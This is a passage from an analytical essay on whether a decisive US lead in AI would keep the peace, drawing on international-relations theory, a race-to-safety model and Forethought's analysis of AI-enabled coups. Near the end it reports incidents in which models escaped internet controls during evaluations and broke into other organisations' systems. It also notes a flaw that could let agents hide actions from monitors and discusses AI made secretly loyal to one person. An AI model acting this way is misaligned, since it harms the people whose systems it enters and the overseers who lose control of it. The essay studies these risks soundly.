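Aschenbrenner's remedy is for the winner to offer shared benefits and noninterference. In Fearon's model, though, the declining state cares about its future bargaining power, which a promise of good treatment does not change. With the numbers used above, China would refrain from attacking only if it kept at least a 44 per cent chance of winning a later war. American medicines and electricity would not give it that chance, but a share of the best chips or a verified limit on both countries might.

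Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength, since this may avert an attack. In the old European balance of power, a state that took new territory was expected to let its neighbours take some too. The United States could do the equivalent today by matching each of its advances with a measure that kept China from falling too far behind. It would then never have a decisive lead, though it might keep a smaller one. Katzke and Futerman similarly think the United States can stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

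A supporter of the decisive lead might hope to make promises binding instead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI may let countries make commitments they cannot break. For instance, two rivals might hand the enforcement of a treaty to systems that both had inspected. This would remove the commitment problem. But these systems do not exist yet, and the country that built them first would be asking its rival to trust them while the rival was deciding whether to attack.

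An ordinary agreement could still help if it came soon enough. While the two sides are only months apart, each can punish the other for cheating, and each has something to trade. NIPP doubts that such an agreement could follow the pattern of nuclear treaties, because AI is a general-purpose technology and governments compete over inputs such as chips, factories and talent rather than over weapons that can be counted and capped. Limiting the largest training runs would avoid part of that objection, but it would still be hard to find out what a commercial data centre is doing.

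Aschenbrenner's offer would come when China had the most to gain from an attack. An offer made years earlier would be safer, but China would then still be strong enough to ask for more than he wants to give.

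## Whether a sole AI power would keep the peace once it led

If the United States or the entente won its lead without a war, peace would depend on how other states responded to the lead (premise 4) and how the leader used it (premise 5). The closest precedent is the period since 1991. Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, studied its first two decades and concluded that a world with one great power still has plenty of wars, and that the great power fights many of them.

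### The wars of a sole superpower

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro accepts part of Wohlforth's argument. He agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, and he thinks the other nuclear-armed states are unlikely to challenge the leader. He calls these states major powers because each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the strongest state attacks it. He classes every other country, including Japan and Germany, as a minor power, and his argument is mainly about a few of these minor powers.

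During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other for protection. It loses that option when there is only one superpower. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, said after his country's defeat in 1991, "We don't have a patron anymore." Most minor powers go along with the leader. But some have old conflicts with the leader's local allies, or dislike the existing order so much that they will take large risks to change it. Monteiro expects these states to try to become strong enough to deter the leader, and nuclear weapons are the surest way to do that. The leader could hardly threaten a nuclear-armed state with invasion, so it has good reason to stop them and may attack before the weapon is ready.

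The wars that follow depend on which of Monteiro's three strategies the leader adopts. Under defensive dominance, the leader tries to preserve the status quo. Minor powers may still arm because they cannot be sure the leader will stay content with it, or they may misjudge how much change the leader will tolerate. Saddam Hussein thought the United States would let him keep Kuwait. Serbian leaders made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999. They also counted on Russia's support, but Russia ended up pressing them to accept NATO's terms.

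Monteiro thinks a war in one place makes it harder for the leading state to keep order elsewhere. Pakistani forces crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir while the United States was busy in Kosovo, but this is weak evidence for his claim because, as he acknowledges, Pakistan had begun planning the operation years before. Pakistan also withdrew after President Clinton told it to, which is the kind of policing Wohlforth had in mind.

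Under offensive dominance, the leader tries to change the status quo and makes demands that threaten another government's survival, and that government refuses them. Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam seems to have hoped that France or Russia would prevent the war, or that American voters would not tolerate the casualties. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons.

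The leader can also disengage and let other regions look after themselves. It would then fight fewer wars, but its former allies and their neighbours might fight more. Monteiro thinks disengagement keeps the leader out of war only if it leaves every region completely, because after a partial withdrawal small states would still wonder whether it might return. The United States has never tried this, so he has no cases to test his claim. He cites a prediction that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then have strong reasons to build nuclear weapons.

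### Counting the years at war

Monteiro supports his case with figures on wars between states since 1816.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

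A great-power year is one calendar year for one great power, so a year with six great powers counts six times. Counting this way makes unipolarity look more unusual than it was. During the 44 years of bipolarity, at least one superpower was at war in up to 14 calendar years, or 32 per cent, which is twice the share in the table. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time. If each had been at war 18 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would have been at war in about 70 per cent of years. The true figure was lower, because the great powers often fought in the same wars, but it could still have been close to the figure for unipolarity.

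The result also depends on the end date. Eleven of the thirteen unipolar war years fall between 2001 and 2011. From 1990 to 2000 the United States was at war in two of eleven years, or 18 per cent, the same as the multipolar average. The difference therefore comes from the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Monteiro himself says the period is too short for a systematic test, and he offers his cases as illustrations.

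Replying in *Article Review 17*, Wohlforth (2012) called these measures a very convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". Both invasions soon turned into campaigns against insurgents on behalf of recognised governments, and those campaigns accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. A theory about how states respond to one another does not obviously explain these campaigns. Wohlforth wrote that unipolarity was "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." by every other measure he listed, including the number of wars, the number of people killed, and a person's chance of dying in organised violence.

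Wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have killed hundreds of thousands of people since he wrote that. They make the record less impressive but do not refute his theory. The first two were mainly civil wars, which the theory does not cover, and Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine after the American lead had shrunk.

Wohlforth and Monteiro agree that unipolarity rules out war between great powers and that the United States has fought often. They disagree about whether unipolarity caused those wars. Wohlforth considers them "permitted but not dictated" by it, so the United States could learn to avoid such wars. After Korea and Vietnam, the United States turned from direct intervention to proxies and covert operations, although the world was still bipolar then. Monteiro expects the fighting to continue as long as American power is preponderant.

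Monteiro has since dropped the comparison between systems. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a debate about his later book, he called it "futile" to ask which polarity produces the most war, because wars are too rare. He maintained only that unipolarity produces them in its own way.

Michael Beckley of Tufts University doubted even that. He pointed out that no country had begun a nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that the superpowers had often clashed with small states during the Cold War. He also argued that a sole superpower has less reason to care about small states, since no rival can exploit them. Monteiro replied that a small state without a patron has more to gain from nuclear weapons and is less dangerous for the superpower to attack. His argument is sensible, but by his own account it explains only one major war in a quarter of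 a century, the invasion of Iraq.

### What an AI leader would have to police

After an American victory, Aschenbrenner's policy of leaving other governments alone while enforcing limits on superintelligence would resemble defensive dominance. By Monteiro's reasoning, a state that feared the leader would want its own superintelligence, just as North Korea wanted the bomb, and the leader would have strong reason to stop it.

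Beckley's reassurance is weaker here. The United States could live with a hostile Cuba in the 1990s because Cuba could do it little harm. If anyone with a large enough data centre and a stolen model could start an intelligence explosion, the leader could not be so relaxed about any country. It would need closer control over the rest of the world than the United States had at the height of its power. In 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons despite American pressure, and Washington had lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001. Neither country was an enemy, and the United States could accept a nuclear-armed India.

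Enforcement would also involve mistakes. In 2003 Washington was convinced that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, but after the invasion it found that Iraq's nuclear programme no longer existed. Evidence of a secret AI project would be harder to interpret, because the computers it would use also have many ordinary uses.

A supporter of the lead could answer that superintelligence would improve intelligence work, and that the leader could disable a suspicious data centre remotely without invading anyone. This might well make enforcement less bloody, but it would also make the decision to use force easier, which worries Christopher Layne, a political scientist at Texas A&M University. In the 2015 roundtable he described a "unipole's temptation", by which a country with overwhelming strength and nobody to restrain it will use force wherever it seems to have little to lose. He lists American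 interventions in Panama, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo, and says that of these only Panama had ever been considered a vital interest.

Layne adds that a leader may fight small countries to impress larger ones. He quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, as saying that any country thinking of making mischief had "a very recent, vivid example" of what the United States could do about it. An AI leader whose most important capabilities were invisible might have even more reason to stage such demonstrations.

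Amodei's entente is closer to offensive dominance, although he hopes to draw countries in and spread democracy mainly by offering benefits. Monteiro accepts that a leader can persuade other states to join it but doubts that persuasion will be enough. The end of the Cold War was more encouraging than Monteiro suggests, since most of Eastern Europe's new governments chose to join the Western alliance, and did so without a war. But the countries that refused to join the entente would be those whose rulers had the most to lose by joining. As their partners left, they would end up in Iraq's position in 1991, with a powerful opponent and no patron.

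China's place in Monteiro's theory depends on whether its nuclear deterrent survives. If it does, China remains a major power that the leader would not dare attack. If AI lets the leader disarm every other state, the theory no longer applies. If China is unsure whether its missiles would survive an attack, it would have the same motives to arm that Monteiro attributes to minor powers, but with the resources of the world's second-largest economy.

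### Making a guarantee believable

*Unrest Assured* ends with the paradox that the more powerful the leader is, the more other states have to fear from it, and the more restraint it must show to avoid war. In Monteiro's words, "unparalleled relative power requires unequaled self-restraint." Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would be one form of restraint, but it would work only if other governments believed it.

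Libya's experience would give them reason to doubt it. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in December 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 the United States, Britain and France bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. The three governments had a serious reason to intervene, because they feared a massacre in Benghazi. But North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had tricked Libya into disarming. A country that led in AI could face the same choice. If a government under its guarantee began killing its own citizens, and the leading country could stop the killing at almost no risk, voters in a democracy would find it hard to accept that a promise to a dictator came first.

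A simple calculation shows why self-interest might also hold back an AI leader less than it held back the United States in the 1990s. Suppose that breaking its promises gives the leader a single gain g, but that other states then stop cooperating, which costs it b every year from the next year on. If the leader values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year, it keeps its word as long as

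g < δb/(1−δ).

With δ at 0.9, the right side is 9b. If foreign cooperation is worth 1 a year, the leader will resist any temptation worth less than 9. If AI can do most of what the leader once needed foreigners for, so that their cooperation is worth only 0.1 a year, the leader will give in to any temptation worth more than 0.9. The United States needed other countries' markets, bases and savings in the 1990s, but a country with superintelligence and robot factories might need them much less.

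John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a great victory can make its power acceptable by placing it within institutions that follow agreed rules. Weaker states gain a say in decisions and some protection against domination. In return, the leader gets willing cooperation, which takes less effort than coercion and may continue after the leader loses its superiority. Democracies are better at making their power acceptable because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials. In NATO, for example, West Germany accepted the leadership of a much stronger United States for forty years and gave up the option of building its own nuclear weapons.

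The invasion of Iraq showed the limits of such institutions. France, Russia and China opposed authorising the war in the United Nations Security Council, but the United States invaded anyway and, as Monteiro notes, none of the three did much to stop it. Ikenberry's supporters could point out that breaking the rules had consequences, since the United States lost a good deal of goodwill and later worked to repair its alliances, but these consequences were too small and came too late to help Iraq.

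Ikenberry's argument also relies partly on nuclear weapons. He writes, in a passage that Layne quotes in the 2015 roundtable, that nuclear deterrence makes American power more tolerable because it prevents the United States from conquering other great powers. If an AI lead removed that protection, institutions would have to reassure other states without it.

The leader's promise would be more believable if other states could punish it for breaking that promise. The leader could leave their nuclear forces alone, or build its largest data centres to run only with the consent of several governments. But if those governments could shut the computers down, the leader could no longer dictate terms to them, and its lead would not be decisive. A decisive lead is therefore hard to combine with a fully credible promise. The best time to set up such arrangements is before the leader wins its lead, while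 it still needs partners and they can still refuse.

### Balancing against an established leader

Layne doubts that other states would accept the leader's position for long, however the leader behaved. He points to the Habsburgs under Charles V and Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler. Each tried to dominate Europe and failed because it overextended itself and other states combined against it. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that balancing against a leader becomes too expensive once it is far enough ahead, and that none of those states got that far.

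The years since 1991 give some support to both views. No coalition formed against the United States. But China grew rich within the American-led economy while following Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its strength and bide its time, then used some of that wealth to build up its armed forces. China may have responded to the American lead by postponing its challenge rather than giving it up.

Monteiro takes a position between these two in the 2015 roundtable. He argues that nuclear weapons protect a state's survival, so it has no need to match the leader's ships and aircraft as long as the leader does not try to change the status quo in the state's region or hold back the state's economic growth by restricting trade, investment or raw materials. If the leader does either, Monteiro expects the state to build up its forces.

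Amodei's strategy does badly on this test because it would deny China the chips it needs for growth and try to win over China's partners. Aschenbrenner's offer does better, but China would still have to accept limits on the most important technology.

Layne thinks Monteiro's view is inconsistent, because if the fear of nuclear war stops a state from challenging a friendly leader, that fear should also stop it from challenging a hostile one. Layne also argues that the weaker state would do better to wait, since economic containment takes a long time to work and may fail. Monteiro answers that the weaker state's position gets worse while it waits. With AI, either could be right. A rival gains nothing by waiting if the leader's advantage keeps growing, but it may catch up without taking any risks if progress slows near some ceiling.

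China's actions fit Monteiro's prediction. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and in May 2024 China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. The Stockholm institute's estimate of China's nuclear arsenal rose from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 600 in 2025. These actions do not prove that American policy was the cause. China created its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American restrictions.

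Balancing against an AI leader might also be cheaper than balancing against the American navy. A rival could hide more missiles, steal a model and pool its chips with other states that felt threatened, without matching the leader's whole economy or fleet. These measures could stop the leader from dictating terms, even if the rival remained weaker. Brooks and Wohlforth's claim that balancing is prohibitively costly is therefore less convincing for AI, unless the leader is so far ahead that stolen models and hidden missiles no longer help.

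Amodei uses the word "unipolar" without addressing most of this debate. His hope that a temporary lead could become durable is about the leader's technical advantage and doesn't account for other states' efforts to reduce it. The larger and more lasting that advantage looks, the more those states have to gain from reducing it.

### Would the entente hold together?

Amodei counts the democracies as one pole, but American companies own most of the best closed models. His plan has members share chips, which they could do without sharing models. An ally that rents access to an American model depends on the company that owns it and on the U.S. government, which can order the company to cut the ally off.

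Weaker allies generally fear that the leader will abandon them and that it will use their dependence to control them. Recent American policy has encouraged both fears. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed an American takeover of Greenland, but withdrew the threat within days. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump scrapped, would have given eighteen close partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips but limited access for others, including Poland, a NATO member.

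Several allies have begun to guard against depending too heavily on American AI. In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That September ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral and became its largest shareholder. South Korea chose five teams of companies in 2025 to develop national models. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

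The allies evidently do not regard American models as shared property, but their projects do not amount to balancing against the United States. They are spending little compared with American companies, and many of the projects run on Nvidia's chips. If their own models became good enough, the allies would depend less on the United States and could more easily refuse to follow its policy towards China.

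Economic pressure on China needs allies' cooperation, and Layne warns that such coalitions are hard to hold together. In 2015 he cited the French president's wish to lift the sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, but the European Union kept renewing them and added far heavier ones after the 2022 invasion. The Netherlands and Japan also tightened their export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, at some cost to their own companies. Allies who share a fear can stay together for a long time, though they may be less willing to if the leader frightens them too.

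The allies also have some power over the leader. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory they use. As long as the United States needs all three, it cannot dictate terms to them, so its promises to them are easier to believe. The allies' leverage would fade if American factories, perhaps designed by AI, could replace these suppliers. China has much less leverage of this kind, though it refines most of the world's rare earths, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them in response to American tariffs.

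## Whether the leader could control its AI and restrain itself

Advocates of a decisive lead in AI cannot take for granted that the leader will control its own AI systems (premise 6) or that it will remain a democracy. Wohlforth, by contrast, could assume that crews would control American aircraft carriers, and he had little reason to doubt that the United States would remain a democracy. Premise 5, that the leader uses its power with restraint, depends partly on who ends up giving the AI systems orders.

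### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* appeared in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's proposal for an entente. Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, calls the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He reasons as follows:

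1. If the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
2. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it goals that are good for people.
3. Machines that are smarter than people, and that nobody controls, will take power.
4. The first country to build AGI therefore loses its power to its own machines, and so does everyone else.

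Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on his claim about China. If he is right that the machines would take power, an American project with no rival would end just as badly. That idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect it to happen. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that it could happen but expect developers to stay in control, so their disagreement with Tegmark is about whether methods of controlling AI will be ready in time.

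Tegmark thinks the leader won't be able to control its AI. Most safety training, he argues, teaches a language model not to say harmful things, which does not stop it from having harmful goals. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The most capable systems also combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and researchers have hardly begun to study how to control them. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He says a company that claims to have a secret one must be lying, because if it lost the race it would want the winner to have the plan too. But a company could have an honest reason for secrecy, since its plan might work only on its own models or reveal how to build them. Even so, a plan that no outsider can examine gives other countries little reason to feel safe.

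Even someone who shares Tegmark's fear might race if the alternative looked worse. One reader who commented on the essay thought this was the crux. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that his estimate for permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acted to prevent it, would be 50 to 75 per cent. Anyone who held those views would probably race. But the two risks are connected, because a dictator could use superintelligence to rule permanently only if he could control it, and controlling it would be no easier for Beijing than for Washington. Someone who gives developers a 10 per cent chance of keeping control should put the risk of such a dictatorship no higher than 10 per cent.

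### Limited AI instead

Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He includes self-driving cars, systems that help develop medicines, and today's military AI. Each country would set safety standards for these tools, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and allow any tool that met them.

AGI would have to pass a similar test. Tegmark notes that regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001 per cent per year. He wants AGI developers to guarantee a comparably precise figure. Until they could, governments would keep AGI off the market and restrict its development, as they do with research that might cause a pandemic. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to work out how to control it.

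He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow. But unlike a country that bans an unsafe drug, a country that forgoes AGI still suffers if its neighbour builds it, whether or not the neighbour keeps control. Self-interest is enough only if both governments believe that nobody can control AGI. If either doubts this, they would again need the inspections that Katzke and Futerman discuss. Tool AI would also include weapons, so the two countries could still compete for a military lead, though probably a smaller one.

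OpenAI's leaders have moved part of the way towards Tegmark's position, though he would stop well before the limits they propose. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

### How much safety a lead buys

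On the problem of control, Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead gives developers time to pause and make their systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model that helps test this claim.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams do not care which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

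When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. How careful it can be depends on the gap, Δ, between it and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

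The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing first place, so its safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's gap (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A gap of 1 is the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a gap of 1 is a one-year lead. A leader four months ahead would then reach a third of full safety when e is 1.

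The result supports Aschenbrenner, since a large enough lead allows complete safety. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Trying to win a lead big enough to dictate terms would probably increase both the lead and the enmity, because the loser would have more to fear. If the lead grew from 0.25 to 0.5 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would still be 50 per cent.

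The number of teams matters too, and so does what they know. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favour merging projects. Knowing about rivals' progress can also make it more dangerous, because a leader that finds a rival close behind will cut its precautions. The peace Wohlforth describes requires a lead that everyone can see, but in the Armstrong model a visible lead is safe only if it is also large.

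In the model, teams choose their precautions once and know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. They cannot sabotage one another, go to war or sign a treaty. A real leader that underrated the danger, or wanted to earn money sooner, might take fewer precautions than its lead allowed.

Most importantly, the model assumes that anyone can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, which Tegmark doubts. If the best possible precautions gave only a 30 per cent chance of keeping control, even a leader with unlimited time would have a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

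### Control in 2026

Building a dangerous system in isolation and testing it before release may not be enough to avoid Tegmark's conclusion, since both safeguards failed at leading laboratories in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and said that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

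Anthropic has reported four incidents, also during cybersecurity evaluations, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not indicated that the models might misbehave so seriously.

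These incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably predict what their most capable models will do or keep them within set limits, which supports Tegmark's claim that control is lagging behind capability. But both companies had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. Anthropic also found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and a model that goes too far in carrying out a task is very different from one that seeks power for itself.

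Developers may also be able to correct some of these faults. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in one test, while two newer models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results outside the simulation. The results also leave open whether anyone could control superintelligence, because a method that works on today's models might fail on a system clever enough to recognise it and get around it.

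### Would companies spend the lead on safety?

Both companies slowed some of their work that summer. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

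In September another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety evaluators, reported weaknesses found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

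Anthropic then delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), though no incident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News, but Anthropic was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work.

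This is good evidence that a leading company will slow down somewhat for safety. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. But Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to pause for six months, and a single company may not be able to pause for that long.

A country's lead over its foreign rivals can be much larger than its best company's lead over domestic competitors. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company. If the leading company pauses for six months, its American competitor passes it after two months and reaches the dangerous stage first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so the pause would help only if the competitor were also careful. The United States can spend most of its eight months on safety only if its leading companies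 slow down together.

The companies might still be more careful with one another than with China. American companies share a government and many customers, so each might mind another's success much less than it would mind China's, and e would then be lower. If complete precautions take a year, a two-month lead allows only a sixth of full safety when e is 1, but two thirds when e is 0.25.

Commercial pressure works against restraint. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's August pause and said that laboratories need to allow enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that market pressure would help decide how long such efforts lasted. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so it has many more investors who may object to delays. It has called for a "lawful, verifiable,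 effective mechanism" for slowing the whole industry, and Amodei wants Congress to write the safety rules into law, but Trump has so far refused to slow development.

Washington could instead merge the companies into one project, as the commission's call for a Manhattan Project might suggest. The project could then use the whole national lead to work on safety without fear of an American competitor. But very few people would control the country's best AI.

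### Power without soldiers or officials

Aschenbrenner fears that robots would free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and police. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that advanced AI could do the same for leaders in democracies, and could replace officials and workers as well. It warns that a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

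The simplest way to seize power with AI would be to make AI systems obey one leader. A president might insist that military robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if an order was illegal. Robots that obeyed even his illegal orders could then carry out a coup for him.

The head of an AI laboratory could do something harder to detect by ordering the company's AI to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass that loyalty on, until the armed forces bought systems that contained it. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can hide its real aims until it gets a chance to act on them. Anthropic's checks before release missed misbehaviour that nobody had tried to conceal, so they might well miss a loyalty that a skilled insider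 had hidden.

A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons or hack into military robots. This is easier if one project is far ahead, because nobody else has AI good enough to check its work. For this reason, Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher with a single leading project, and recommends that governments avoid creating such a project unless they need it to reduce other dangers. Armstrong and colleagues instead advise merging projects. Merging reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it also removes the competitors who could expose or resist a coup.

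One objection is that coups are very rare in mature democracies, and that generals would be careful about handing their weapons to machines. Forethought agrees that today's AI could not do any of this. But it notes that plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a country would be at risk long before it had replaced all its soldiers with machines. If robots took years to build, the danger would grow slowly, giving legislators and courts time to respond.

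Forethought proposes that companies train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let independent experts search it for hidden loyalties, and protect it even from their own senior executives. Companies would also share their best systems with several institutions, so that no small group had sole access to them. It also proposes that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person could command enough of it to seize power. A determined president might try to remove these protections, but removing some of them would require other people's consent, and a leader who saw no easy opportunity might never try.

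Some of these measures would make a lead harder to keep. Aschenbrenner wants very few people to have access to the best models, so that China cannot steal them, whereas Forethought wants enough people to have access that they can keep one another in check. A government could share access without sharing the weights, for example by letting Congress and the courts use the models on secure computers. But every additional user or auditor would give spies another possible target.

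### If the leader stops being a democracy

Amodei and Aschenbrenner ask the world to trust a democratic leader partly because voters, courts and a free press can restrain it. A coup would remove those restraints and leave the AI with the kind of government that the lead was supposed to protect other countries from. Forethought warns that if AI had already given the country a decisive lead, the new rulers could effectively control the rest of the world and perhaps stay in power indefinitely.

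The longer a lead lasts, the more likely the leading country is to lose its democracy during it. If the chance were 1 per cent each year, it would be about 26 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over a century. In Amodei's "eternal 1991", even a very small yearly risk would eventually add up to a large one. A shorter lead would give a future dictator less time to use it, but would also give the democracies less of the lasting security that Amodei wants.

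An army of obedient machines could make war more likely even without a coup, because a president who commanded one would depend much less on soldiers' willingness to fight and on public support for the war. A freely elected president who respected all his citizens' rights might still find it much easier to attack another country.

The race may make democratic control harder to keep. Forethought expects fear of a foreign rival to push governments to deploy military AI before putting safeguards in place. China could therefore doubt an American promise of noninterference even if it trusted the president who made it, because it could not know who would command American AI in ten years. A rule that no one person may control most of the country's military AI would offer some reassurance, since it would also make a surprise attack harder to order. But China would want proof that the rule was working,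 which would require the United States to show foreign inspectors how it commands some of its most secret weapons.
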